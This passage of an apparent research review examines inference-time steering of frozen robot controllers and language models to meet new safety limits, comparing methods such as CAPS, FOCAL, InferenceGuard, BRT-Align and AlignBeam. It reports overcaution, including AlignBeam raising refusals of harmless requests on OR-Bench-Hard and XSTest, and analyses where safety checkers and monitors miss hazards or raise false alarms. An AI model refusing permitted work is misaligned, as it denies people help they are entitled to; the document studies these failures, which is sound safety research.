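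The explanation fits the noisy prior less well. Hossain and colleagues describe the product as staying near the frozen controller, but with the noisy prior it lost more than half of that controller's reward. This loss probably occurred because the noise made the prior's proposals wrong without making them much less confident. Such damage is especially concerning for an operator because a prior trained on unsuitable data can also be confidently wrong. The formula protects against a prior whose proposals are uncertain, but it cannot detect a confident mistake.

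### Disturbing a competent controller

In another 5,850 runs, Hossain and colleagues used harder datasets for the same three robots. The "medium-replay" datasets contain records from controllers that were still learning, and the "medium-expert" datasets mix mediocre and expert performances. Each group has nine combinations of robot and goal. Steering did harm in the following numbers of cases:

| α | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
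|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Medium-expert | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The paper states that steering harmed all nine medium-expert cases at every setting, but its results show harm in eight at every setting except 0.9. It also states that steering harmed 15 of the 18 cases even at the best setting for each, but the detailed results show harm in eight, seven of them medium-expert cases. In two hopper cases, the best setting raised the reward, by 109 points in one and 1,093 in the other.

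The losses were still severe. The frozen walker controller earned 4,920 points, but the combination earned between 62 and 399 with the speed goal because the walker soon fell over. The half-cheetah's score fell from 4,796 points to below zero at every setting, which means it ran backward when the goal was to run fast.

Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the controller's existing competence. A controller that already performs near its limit has little to gain, and any change is likely to make it worse. This explanation is plausible for the walker and the half-cheetah. It would explain why the two improvements came from the hopper, whose frozen controller earned only 1,469 points and had room to improve.

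But the prior may have contributed at least as much to the poor results. On its own, the speed prior earned −334 points with the half-cheetah and −16 with the walker, so the combinations did about as badly as the worse of their two parts. If the prior was also very confident, even an α of 0.9 would have given it most of the control. Another method left the frozen walker controller largely intact, shifting each action only slightly in the direction that raised a pessimistic estimate of the reward. With this method, the walker earned 3,293 points with the speed goal and about 5,000 with each of the others. A competent controller can therefore still perform well under some kinds of steering.

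The scoring also exaggerates some of the harm. For the harder datasets, the detailed results list the simulator's original reward instead of the reward under the new goal. When the half-cheetah was steered toward efficiency, its best score was 4,451 points, 345 below the frozen controller's. Part of that loss may come from saving effort, as the new goal required, but that would not explain a walker falling over.

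### A maze that no method solved

The failures in AntMaze had a different cause. In this task, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and earns a reward only if it reaches the target. Hossain and colleagues trained a controller by imitation for each of two mazes, and neither reached the target. The main text gives 0 successes in 125 episodes per maze, while the appendix gives 75 episodes per method. Every steering method also scored zero, including the product, the average and three methods guided by reward estimates. The robot kept moving until time ran out and did not fall.

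Steering worsened a behavior that the walker's frozen controller performed well. In AntMaze, the frozen controller already could not solve the maze, and adjusting its actions did not produce the missing route. An operator would respond to these failures differently, because turning the steering off restores the walker's original performance but leaves the ant unable to solve the maze.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the steered versions scored zero because the frozen controller did. But the prior also scored zero on its own, without the frozen controller. Because the experiment combined two controllers that both failed, it does not show whether a good prior could have led the robot through the maze, or how much an incompetent frozen controller would have hindered the robot.

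The experiment also does not show how rare success was. If the episodes were independent, 75 failures in a row would still be compatible with a success rate of nearly 4 percent. The robot always executed the mean action, so repeating an episode did not show what the controller would do if it sampled its actions. Random sampling seems unlikely to solve a maze that takes hundreds of steps, but the experiment did not test this.

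### Tightening a limit beyond the data

In the experiments with priors, the reward changed after training. Other researchers have kept the reward fixed and changed a limit on cost, which is closer to how many safety rules change. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It defines cost as the total torque a robot applies to its joints, since heavy use wears out the motors, and trains a transformer on records labeled with their total cost. At run time, the operator includes a cost limit in the model's input, much like a prompt.

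The model then proposes several actions, each with a predicted reward. A checker, trained on the same records, predicts the future cost of each action and rejects any whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining allowance. The robot executes the action with the highest predicted reward among those left. When Zhang and colleagues compared versions with and without the checker, the model without it exceeded its limit in 56 percent of tests, so the limit in the input was often not enough by itself.

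Zhang and colleagues tested four cost limits, all within the range of the recorded costs, on each of three half-cheetah datasets. The model met 11 of the 12 limits. It missed a limit of 3,928 on the smallest dataset, which has only 202 recorded runs. About 20 of those runs had costs within the limit, so the data did contain compliant behavior, but the model's runs had an average cost of 4,203. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there were too few recorded runs.

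They then removed the runs with costs below 3,928 and tested the model with five limits from 3,700 to 3,900. It exceeded all five. The model did respond to the limits, since its average cost fell from 4,164 at a limit of 3,900 to 4,046 at a limit of 3,700, but even its lowest average was well within the range of the remaining runs. The results for looser limits are identical to those from the earlier experiment, which leaves some doubt about whether Zhang and colleagues retrained the model after removing the runs. If they did not, the model failed even though its training data included some runs of the required kind.

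To fix this, they had the robot collect new runs while aiming for costs below the limits. They labeled each run with its actual cost and trained the model further on both the old and new runs. After 200 new runs, the model met all five limits, with average costs of 3,656 to 3,837.

The repair worked, but it changed the model's weights, so it was not steering. The 200 runs also nearly doubled the original dataset of 202. The repair also depended on the robot being able to practice. A simulated half-cheetah can exceed its torque limit many times without real harm, but a hospital cannot let a system break a new safety rule until it learns to comply. Zhang and colleagues report only the costs for this experiment, so it is unclear how much reward the robot lost.

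### Preparing for limits in advance

Another approach is to train a cautious policy from the start and use it when a limit becomes tight. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy to maximize reward and another to minimize cost. Their method, called CAPS, also learns to estimate the future reward and cost of an action. At each step it works as follows:

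1. Each policy proposes an action.
2. CAPS adds the action's estimated future cost to the cost already incurred and discards the action if the total exceeds the limit.
3. Among the remaining actions, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward.
4. If none remains, it picks the action with the lowest estimated cost.

With CAPS, an operator can change the safety limit at any time without retraining. Chemingui and colleagues tested it on 38 simulated tasks, in which robots avoid hazards, run below a speed limit or drive in traffic. When they averaged the results over three limits, CAPS met the limits on 34 tasks, compared with 19 for the best earlier method.

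Its performance depended strongly on how tight the limits were. In the table below, the first number in each pair of limits applies to tasks from two of the three test suites, and the second to tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, where costs are higher.

| Cost limits | Tasks on which CAPS met the limit, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 |
| 15 and 30 | 31 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 |

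Chemingui and colleagues call the result at the tightest limits reasonable because the task designers had higher limits in mind. But this row is the most instructive one for a safety rule added after training. The fallback in step 4 can at best choose the most cautious action available, so CAPS will break the limit if even that action is not cautious enough.

Their safety theorem has the same restriction. Assuming that CAPS estimates the lowest achievable cost exactly, its expected total cost is at most

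max(lowest achievable cost, limit) + T · ε,

where T is the number of steps. The number ε measures luck. It is the largest difference in lowest achievable future cost between two states that the same action might lead to. If the best possible policy incurs a cost of 12 and the operator sets a limit of 10, the theorem promises only 12, even in a world without chance. With 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.05, it allows another 50.

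Errors in the cost estimates probably also caused some of the failures. When Chemingui and colleagues replaced these estimates with separate ones for each of the two policies, the estimated costs of both actions were frequently above the limit. CAPS then fell back on the action with the lowest estimated cost so often that it earned little reward. The counts of missed limits do not separate cases where the policies offered no acceptable action from cases where CAPS misjudged the actions they did offer.

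### Recombining cautious records

In *GAS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to get more out of the same kind of data by joining good stretches from different recorded runs. Their method cuts each run into stretches of many lengths. For each state, it learns roughly how much reward the better stretches earned from there without exceeding a given cost. The estimate gives more weight to the best outcomes without relying on a single lucky one. The policy learns to imitate the actions that began those stretches, and the operator can set a new cost limit at run time.

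The experiments covered 12 tasks, with limits of 10, 20 and 30 percent of the highest recorded cost. Averaged over these limits, GAS had acceptable costs on all 12 tasks and CAPS on 8. GAS may still have exceeded the 10 percent limit on some tasks, since staying well below the other two limits would have brought its average down.

The success of GAS is consistent with the failure of SaFormer beyond its data, because the data for GAS contained plenty of cautious behavior. Liu and colleagues note that most of the recorded transitions led to low costs and low rewards. The records seldom showed a low cost together with a high reward, and recombining the records helped GAS achieve both. An extremely cautious method in the same tests incurred only 3 percent of the permitted cost on average over eight of the tasks, but earned little more than half as much reward as GAS. It was easy to make these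 robots comply, but hard to make them do the job well at the same time. A clinic whose assistant almost never makes a referral has no such supply of compliant behavior.

All three methods also require the cost to be defined before training. SaFormer, CAPS and GAS learn from records labeled with that cost, and only the limit changes later. If a robot were trained with a limit on its torque and its owner later told it to keep off the lawn, none of the methods could estimate how far an action would take it across the grass. Someone would have to relabel the old records and retrain at least the part that estimates costs. Zhang and colleagues added their cost labels after the data had been collected, so relabeling is possible when the records contain the necessary information.

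### Fewer bad examples

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, described FOCAL, a method that tries to avoid every violation instead of keeping violations within an allowance. It learns one estimator for reward and another for hazard, which is the worst violation still to come after an action. At each step, a generative model trained on the records proposes 16 actions. FOCAL discards those that the hazard estimator classifies as unsafe and executes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If it discards all 16, it executes the one with the lowest estimated hazard. When the robot is in a dangerous state, FOCAL also narrows the range from which it draws proposals, so they stay close to the model's most typical behavior.

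FOCAL met the cost limits on all 26 tasks in its main tests. CAPS met equally tight limits on only 18 of 38 tasks, but the two sets of tasks were different, and Keswani and colleagues did not change FOCAL's limits after training.

They also trained FOCAL with less information about where the danger lies. For three running robots, they kept only the fifth of the recorded runs with the lowest costs and trained it again. It incurred no cost in any of the tests, but its reward usually fell:

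| Robot | Reward with all records | Reward with the lowest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Hopper | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Keswani and colleagues caution that this test reduces coverage but does not eliminate it, because the remaining runs still contain some violations. Fewer than 3 percent of the original runs had no violations, too few to train on.

In the SaFormer experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the runs that complied with the limit their model would later face, and the model could not comply. Keswani and colleagues instead removed the runs with the most violations, which made cautious behavior a larger share of the remaining data. FOCAL could then stay safe by staying close to the data, much as Li and colleagues' pessimistic hopper stayed upright after they replaced its rewards. The result is reassuring for an operator with few examples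 of accidents, but not for one with few examples of the behavior a new rule requires.

### Missing proposals and mistaken checkers

Keswani and colleagues' data give some idea of how often FOCAL had no acceptable proposal to choose from and how often its checker made a mistake.

On three tasks, the researchers examined the steps that preceded a violation later in the same run. In 13 to 26 percent of these steps, the hazard checker had approved the robot's action. The checker seems to have missed a hazard in these cases, although a later action may have caused the violation. In the other 74 to 87 percent, the robot took an action that the checker had flagged as unsafe. FOCAL takes a flagged action only when all 16 proposals fail the check, so in most of these steps it had no approved action to choose.

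More proposals might have helped in some of those steps. In others, an earlier mistake may already have put the robot in a state where no action could prevent a violation. The checker was also too strict at times. On the same three tasks, it rejected all the proposals in 22 to 32 percent of the steps that were not followed by a violation.

Keswani and colleagues varied the number of proposals on five tasks. With the hopper, going from one proposal to 16 raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.83 and eliminated the remaining cost, but going to 64 lowered the reward slightly, to 0.79. With the walker, 64 proposals cut the cost from 50 to 31 percent of the limit, but the reward fell from 0.75 to 0.69. A single proposal met the limit on all five tasks, so most of the safety came from training, and choosing among proposals only improved on it. If the policy had been trained without any information about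 the costs, safety would have depended entirely on the choice at run time.

### Choosing, searching and guiding

Methods for steering robots that learned from demonstrations differ in how much they add to the frozen policy. The system by Wu, Tian and colleagues that picks a suitable grip on a mug adds nothing, since it only chooses among the policy's own proposals.

A more active approach is to search over the random noise from which a diffusion policy starts. If the policy adds no further randomness as it refines the noise into a plan, the same starting noise always gives the same plan. A system can then keep the noise that led to the best plan so far, change it slightly and try again. Suppose one plan in a million keeps a delivery robot off the grass. If similar noises give similar plans and the score measures how many meters of grass each plan crosses, the search can find such a plan much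 faster than random drawing because it can build on each small improvement. With a pass-or-fail score, the search has no guidance until it happens on a plan that passes.

Such a search can make rare behavior practical to reach, but it can only find plans that the frozen policy produces from some noise. The system can also choose noise of a kind that was very rare in training. This gives it more plans to choose from, but there is less reason to expect that the robot can carry out the added ones.

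DynaGuide, by Du and Song, goes further by using gradient guidance from a separate dynamics model that predicts the results of the robot's movements. Du and Song report that this produced behaviors that were rare in the policy's own output, and even some new ones. This is consistent with the limits on choosing among a model's own outputs, because the dynamics model is a second source of knowledge.

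A policy trained by imitation learns how often people choose each action. If one demonstration in a hundred shows someone pressing a switch, the policy will press it about once in a hundred attempts. A dynamics model trained on the same demonstrations learns what happens when a robot arm moves toward a switch, whether or not people usually want that. It can therefore predict the effects of a behavior that the policy rarely produces. The operator then supplies the preference that the demonstrations lacked.

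To produce new behavior, the system relies on the dynamics model, which may have learned from additional records or may be able to predict a new combination of movements from familiar parts. Either way, the behavior is new only for the frozen policy, and the whole system still depends on records of how objects respond.

An operator with a safety requirement to meet would want to know which of these explanations applies. They could test this by removing every record of the required outcome from the dynamics model's training data, retraining the model and repeating the experiment. If the robot still succeeds, the model has generalized from other movements. If it fails, the original steering worked because someone had already recorded the behavior, and a new rule would require new recordings. Counting how often the unsteered policy succeeds in a few thousand attempts would also show whether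 the guidance created the behavior or only made it more frequent.

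## Experiments with language models steered for safety

Researchers can separate rare behavior from faulty checking more easily in language models than in robots, because they can draw thousands of drafts with little effort. Huang and colleagues did so with mathematics and science questions. Their experiments measure accuracy, not safety, but they show how a checker's quality determines whether more drafts help.

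### More drafts, better and worse checkers

The questions came from three standard tests: about 1,000 grade-school word problems (GSM8K), 512 harder mathematics problems (MATH), and about 200 college-level multiple-choice questions (MMLU). For each question, Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 draft answers from a small open model, then sampled repeatedly from this pool to simulate using different numbers of drafts. They used five such models, with four reward models as checkers. With Mistral-7B as the frozen model, accuracy changed as follows relative to a single draft.

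| Task and checker | Best-of-N with 8,192 drafts | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, smallest checker | −12% | +4% |
| MATH, smallest checker | −20% | +10% |
| GSM8K, largest checker | +64% | +53% |
| MATH, largest checker | +102% | +91% |

On GSM8K with the smallest checker, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose and then fell as the number of drafts (N) grew. By 8,192 drafts, it did worse than no selection at all. No turning point applies generally, because accuracy never fell with some combinations of model, task and checker. On one question that Huang and colleagues examined closely, the largest checker gave its highest score to a right answer, so more drafts could only help.

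Pessimism prevented most of the losses, but it also gave up some of the gains from a good checker. The comparison favors pessimism because the researchers picked the best β for each case, while best-of-N always used all 8,192 drafts. When they also tuned N, the two methods performed about equally well. An operator who trusts the checker may therefore do better with plain best-of-N.

These tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, so the methods could not succeed by declining to answer. But Best-of-N more than doubled Mistral's accuracy on MATH, so for a large share of the questions, the pool of sampled answers contained a right one that a checker could find.

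### A claim of almost-sure safety

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, claim much more for their method, InferenceGuard. It treats generating a response as a constrained Markov decision process in which each token can add to a safety cost and the total must stay within a limit. It tracks how much of the limit remains and, in theory, gives an infinite penalty to any response that uses it up. If the best policy has a finite average penalty, it must stay within the limit with probability one, since any positive chance of an infinite penalty would make the average infinite.

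The theorem behind InferenceGuard assumes that some policy always complies. This is a mild assumption for a ban, since the model can comply by refusing, but a strong one for a rule that requires action. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which InferenceGuard only approximates by searching. It generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and repeats. If no continuation looks safe, it blocks the tokens it just used at each position and tries again. If the second attempt fails, it continues anyway. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a correct selection rule does not determine how many samples the search will need.

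Another assumption is that costs are never negative, so once a response's total cost exceeds the limit, it cannot fall back below it. But the cost model in the experiments gave negative scores, and one unsteered model had an average cost of −2.89.

Ji and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca and Beaver, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts that often invite harmful answers. Only Beaver had safety training. The table gives the share of responses within the cost limit.

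| Method | Alpaca | Beaver |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.5% | 75.9% |
| Best of 200 drafts | 60.1% | 97.8% |
| Best of 500 drafts | 65.7% | not reported |
| Step-by-step search, 128 continuations | 58.9% | 97.4% |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with a trained value network | 91.0% | 100% |

The best-of-N rows for Alpaca give the most information about missing behavior. For a third of the prompts, 500 drafts did not include a safe one, although twenty would almost always have been enough if every prompt had the same 29.5 percent chance of a safe draft. The checker is unlikely to be the cause, because the same cost model chose the drafts and judged the result. Safe responses were probably common for some prompts and very rare for others. A prompt with a 0.6 percent chance of a safe draft would produce at least one in 500 tries about 95 percent of the time, so most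 of the prompts that failed probably had a lower chance.

InferenceGuard met the limit on many of these prompts with far fewer continuations. Step-by-step selection alone does not explain this, since an ordinary step-by-step search met the limit only 58.9 percent of the time. The main difference seems to be the second attempt with blocked tokens. Blocking steers the model away from its most likely wordings, which changes the distribution that continuations are selected from.

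The 100 percent figure for Beaver means that the cost model rated every response as safe, after helping to select those same responses. It does not show how many harmful responses the cost model wrongly rated as safe. The helpfulness results have the same problem, because the reward model that measured them had also guided the search. The average reward rose from 6.15 to 6.81 for Alpaca and from 5.83 to 10.27 for Beaver.

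Refusals count as safe, and several of the published InferenceGuard responses are refusals. A method can also score well on safety while giving poor answers. In the same tests, ARGS, which picks one token at a time, kept 81.6 percent of Alpaca's responses within the limit when the cost model guided it. However, its average reward fell to 0.19, and its sample answers are fragments that make little sense.

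### Editing the model's hidden states

Activation steering has done worse than sampling on the same prompts. Ji and colleagues also tested RE-Control, a method that trains a network to predict the final score from the model's hidden states and then shifts those states to raise the prediction. The share of safe responses rose only from 29.47 to 29.5 percent for Alpaca and from 75.89 to 75.9 percent for Beaver. The low success rates that Fan and colleagues found across 150 traits suggest that fixed steering vectors have been unreliable too.

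Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, got better results by deciding when to intervene. Their method, BRT-Align, uses reachability analysis, a control engineering technique that identifies the states from which a system will end in failure. It trains a network to predict, from the hidden state at one layer, the lowest safety score that the rest of the response will reach. If the predicted score is above a threshold, the system leaves the hidden state unchanged. Otherwise it samples small changes to the hidden state and applies the one with the highest predicted score.

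A classifier of offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets, scored the responses for safety. By this measure, the five frozen models already gave safe responses to between 86 and 99.6 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the dataset. Karnik and Bansal tested steering on the remaining prompts. The table gives the share of the unsafe responses that each method made inoffensive, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

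| Frozen model | RE-Control | BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33% ± 19 | 85% ± 1 |
| Llama2-7b | 48% ± 26 | 73% ± 6 |
| Ministral-8B | 38% ± 20 | 69% ± 17 |
| Falcon-7B | 17% ± 1 | 54% ± 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% ± 0.2 | 67% ± 4 |

The variation between training runs matters as much as the average results. On Llama2-7b, one training run of RE-Control might repair a quarter of the offensive responses and another three quarters, even if only the random seed differs. An operator would therefore have to test the specific copy it deploys, and test again whenever it retrains the steering network.

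These prompts are hard cases only in a limited sense. The frozen models always chose the most likely token, so each prompt had a single unsteered response. A model that gives an offensive response this way may still write an inoffensive one in half of its random drafts. This may have happened with Llama2-7b, since RE-Control's network flagged none of the offensive completions, yet its nudges made 48 percent of them inoffensive. The nudges may have carried useful information that the flags did not, or almost any disturbance may have been enough. Random nudges of the same size would be a good control.

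Karnik and Bansal measured how similar the response was to the prompt in meaning, not how helpful it was. This similarity usually fell with steering. On Llama2-7b it was 0.52 with BRT-Align and 0.60 with RE-Control. A refusal would count as a success, and so would any harmless change of subject. In one example, the unsteered model continued a question by describing a crime, and the steered model continued it with a request to imagine being in the shoes of a snowstorm.

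BRT-Align also raised many false alarms. On Llama2-7b its monitor caught 98 percent of the offensive completions but flagged 25 percent of the inoffensive ones. On a dataset where 86 percent of responses are inoffensive before steering, those rates would mean that about 60 percent of the flagged responses needed no correction.

### Leaving safe responses alone

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) try to limit such unnecessary interventions. They train a small network on the frozen model's hidden states to estimate the value function V, here the chance of a safe ending. At each step, the system accepts a token only if its estimated V is at least a threshold c. It tries up to 40 candidate tokens, and if all fail, it uses the one with the highest V.

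A low threshold leaves more safe responses untouched. If V were exact and every prompt had the same probability p of a safe response, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs would be at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p.

When p is 0.86 and c is 0.5, the bound is about 16 percent. When p is 0.01, keeping the bound at 10 percent requires a threshold of about 0.001, so the filter would reject only tokens that leave less than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a safe response. Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering with exact values never makes a model less safe, but with such a low threshold their theorems guarantee no more than the 1 percent chance of a safe response that the model started with. The guarantee of leaving safe responses alone is therefore most useful when the model is already safe most of the time.

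Because the estimates of V are not exact, Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold by testing it on safe responses set aside beforehand. This gives a conformal guarantee: the share of safe responses that are disturbed stays below a chosen level on average, however poor the estimates are, as long as new safe responses resemble those set aside. The procedure requires a supply of safe responses, and in the experiments 79 to 86 percent of the 1,000 responses set aside were safe. If the clinic's assistant made a proper referral once in 10,000 drafts, a set of 1,000 drafts would probably contain none.

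In one comparison, the method raised the share of harmless responses on three datasets from 84, 76 and 86 percent to about 93 percent on each. A rival method that reweights all tokens by their estimated values reached between 80 and 91 percent. However, the method achieved its results with Einbinder and colleagues setting the permitted rate of unnecessary intervention at 45, 85 and 65 percent. An intervention may replace only a word or two, but at these settings the method could often alter responses that were already safe.

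The method held up fairly well against noise added to the estimates. With noise twice as large as the estimates' normal variation, harmlessness fell from 93.5 to 87.5 percent on the dataset with the lowest starting rate and hardly changed on another. A filter that acts at every token can correct at one step what it missed at the previous one. However, noise that is independent at each step is an easy test, because a checker that applies a rule incorrectly makes the same mistake every time.

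The language model that judged harmlessness had also labeled the training data for V. The researchers checked 280 of its verdicts and agreed with 91 percent.

Refusals count as harmless but unhelpful here, a stricter standard than in the other safety experiments. Overall, the method was about as helpful as its rivals at a given level of safety, and sometimes more helpful. But the definition of helpfulness is peculiar, because the judge had to call a response helpful if it did what the user asked, even if the request was criminal, and unhelpful if it offered a safe alternative. The clinic's patient asks for a Thursday appointment, so an assistant that follows the new rule and passes her to a nurse instead could be scored as unhelpful.

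### Borrowing refusals from another model

The methods described so far rely on the frozen model to write the safe response. AlignBeam, by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), instead gets the opening from a second, safety-trained model with 3 billion parameters. By default, it weights the two models' probabilities equally for the first six tokens. It develops three openings, has the frozen model finish each of them, and returns the response that a language-model judge rates safest.

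Refusal is the main measure of success. A response counts as a refusal if it contains any of 22 standard phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize." The table gives the share of harmful requests that five frozen models refused on two benchmarks combined.

| Frozen model | No steering | AlignBeam |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.5% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9% | 90.8% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 28.1% | 91.1% |
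| MedLlama-3-8B | 34.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 84.6% | 92.1% |

Apart from the mathematics model, the final refusal rates are nearly the same whether a model started at 17 percent or 85 percent, as one would expect if the second model supplies the refusals. To test this, Chawla and colleagues replaced the second model with a version that had no safety training. Llama's refusal rate on AdvBench, one of the two benchmarks, fell from 94.4 to 69.4 percent, still far above the unsteered 17.5 percent. They attribute the remaining gain to the search over several openings. That seems doubtful, because choosing among openings without further mixing gave only 30.4 percent in another test. The replacement probably refused many requests itself, as the untuned Qwen3-8B-Base did.

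Refusal is an unusually easy behavior to transfer to a model. On AdvBench, mixing three tokens raised Llama's refusal rate to 92.7 percent. Once a response opens with a standard refusal, the system also cuts it off after about 20 more tokens, because base models have not learned what should follow and tend to make things up. The frozen model therefore has very little to do. The mathematics model had to do more, and with six mixed tokens it refused but then answered the harmful request anyway, so Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens. In the clinic, the opening words would only begin the required behavior, and the assistant would still have to forward the message and confirm receipt.

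The system also picks up the second model's excessive caution. Llama's refusal rate rose from 11.0 to 22.3 percent on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound suspicious, and from 5.6 to 40.0 percent on XSTest. The size of the XSTest increase is uncertain because some of its prompts deserve a refusal and a separate run with the same main settings gave 24.4 percent. Changing the weight given to the second model made little difference on OR-Bench-Hard, which suggests that the remedy is a better second model.

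Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only slightly, from 77.0 to 76.6 percent on GSM8K and from 13.1 to 12.7 percent on a medical test, where it was already too low to fall much further. But Chawla and colleagues measured this with a single opening and no judge, whereas the safety results come from the version with three openings.

### Prompts, fixed openings and filters on the same requests

Chawla and colleagues also tried simpler methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones.

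| Method | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (Sorry-Bench) | Harmless (OR-Bench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.5% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Safety prompt | 15.6% | 15.2% | 14.7% |
| Fixed refusal opening | 97.7% | 63.0% | 23.7% |
| AlignBeam | 94.4% | 61.4% | 22.3% |
| LlamaGuard filter on responses | 99.4% | 83.4% | 34.6% |

The safety prompt slightly improved results on one set of harmful requests and slightly worsened them on the other. Starting the response with a ready-made refusal worked about as well as AlignBeam and didn't need a second model. LlamaGuard, a classifier that blocks responses it labels unsafe, stopped more harmful requests than any other method, but also more harmless ones. If a rule requires only a refusal, an operator should try these cheaper methods first.

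Steering can also make a safety-trained model less safe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had instruction and safety training, gave harmless responses to 95 to 99.8 percent of the requests in three standard tests, and AlignBeam did not improve on that. On longer prompts designed to disguise a harmful request, AlignBeam lowered the model's score from 62.2 to 52.0 percent.

The choice of measure can change these results greatly. When Chawla and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the second model, only 7.1 percent of the responses on AdvBench contained a standard refusal phrase, but a separate judge rated 99.6 percent of them harmless. The second model had declined politely in words that were not on the list of refusal phrases. The judge, however, can overcount good responses. It rated 52.5 percent of the unsteered base model's responses harmless, many of them because they were incoherent.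 An operator who wants to know how often a model already does the right thing could get 17.5 percent by counting refusal phrases or 52.5 percent by using the judge on the same responses.

### Varying how rare the behavior is

All four safety experiments test prohibitions, so a model can pass by refusing, changing the subject or, in some experiments, producing nonsense. Success shows that steering can suppress harmful text, but it is weak evidence that steering can produce an action that the frozen model almost never takes. Most of the unsteered models would also usually have produced a safe response within a few drafts. Alpaca's failures after 500 drafts are the clearest exception.

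Chawla and colleagues come closest to varying the starting rate, but their five models also differ in training, subject and vocabulary, and none starts with a refusal rate near zero. A cleaner experiment would use copies of one model that differ only in the probability p of the required behavior. The clinic could fine-tune three copies of its assistant on conversations in which a proper referral follows 10 percent, 0.1 percent or 0.001 percent of chest-pain messages, and then freeze the copies. Fine-tuning can shift such rates easily. Chawla and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples substantially reduced a model's refusals.

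The researchers would have to measure p in each copy before steering it, because a model trained on a given share of examples may not reproduce that share. They would also need p for each type of message, since Alpaca had hardly any safe drafts for a large group of prompts, which its average did not show. Measuring a small p by direct counting takes many drafts. If one draft in 100,000 contains a referral, the researchers would need about ten million drafts to see 100 referrals.

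A run should count as a success only if the message is in the nurse's inbox and the patient has a confirmation, so a refusal counts as a failure. Software can verify both conditions, and the steering method should not have access to the result. Running every method once with this exact check to judge its drafts and once with a trained reward model would separate two kinds of failure. If sampling fails even with the exact check, the referral was too rare to appear in the number of drafts allowed. If it fails only with the reward model, the referral was among the drafts but the reward model did not select it.

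If p matches the training shares and is the same for every message, best-of-N with sixteen drafts and an exact check should succeed on about 81 percent of messages for the first copy, 1.6 percent for the second and 0.016 percent for the third. Prompting, activation steering or a second model might do much better. If one does, the researchers could find out where the behavior came from by removing the examples used to build the prompt or steering vector, or by replacing the second model with one that has never made a referral.

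## Experiments on whether further training removes the limit

When steering fails because a model almost never produces the required behavior, further training may help, depending on the kind of training. Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning on its own answers. The model answers a question several times, a checker scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If none of the answers is right, there is nothing to reinforce, so this training can fail for the same reason as best-of-N.

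### Why failed samples give no signal

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, derive this for a common training algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of responses, gives each one a reward r_i, and computes its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one response in a group of eight earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful response has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero.

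Suppose the clinic trains its assistant this way, with 128 messages per update and eight drafts for each message. If one draft in 10,000 contains a proper referral, about one update in ten includes a success. If only one draft in a million does, about one update in a thousand includes a success. The assistant can still learn a rare behavior, since each success makes the next one more likely, but the clinic may have to generate a great many useless drafts first.

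Training on a written demonstration removes the wait. To see why, suppose a single score z determines the probability of a referral, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward increases z in proportion to the slope of p, which is p(1 − p). Training on a demonstration uses the slope of log p, which is 1 − p. When p is one in a million, the demonstration pushes the score up about a million times as strongly.

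Training can get a signal in other ways. A teacher model can write demonstrations that people cannot. A curriculum starts with cases in which the model sometimes succeeds, such as messages that mention "chest pain" outright, and moves on to vaguer ones. Partial credit rewards a draft that forwards the message but does not confirm receipt. An exploration bonus rewards responses that differ from earlier ones, even if they fail. SaFormer's 200 new runs, which brought it within its tighter limits, also supplied behavior that its records lacked.

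### What pass@k measures

To find out whether training has added an ability, researchers compare pass@k before and after. For one question, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right, like the clinic's chance of finding a proper referral among k drafts. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions. Researchers usually draw n answers, count the c right ones, and estimate pass@k as

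1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k),

the share of all possible sets of k answers that include a right one.

Suppose a benchmark is half easy and half hard questions, and training changes the chance of a right answer as follows.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

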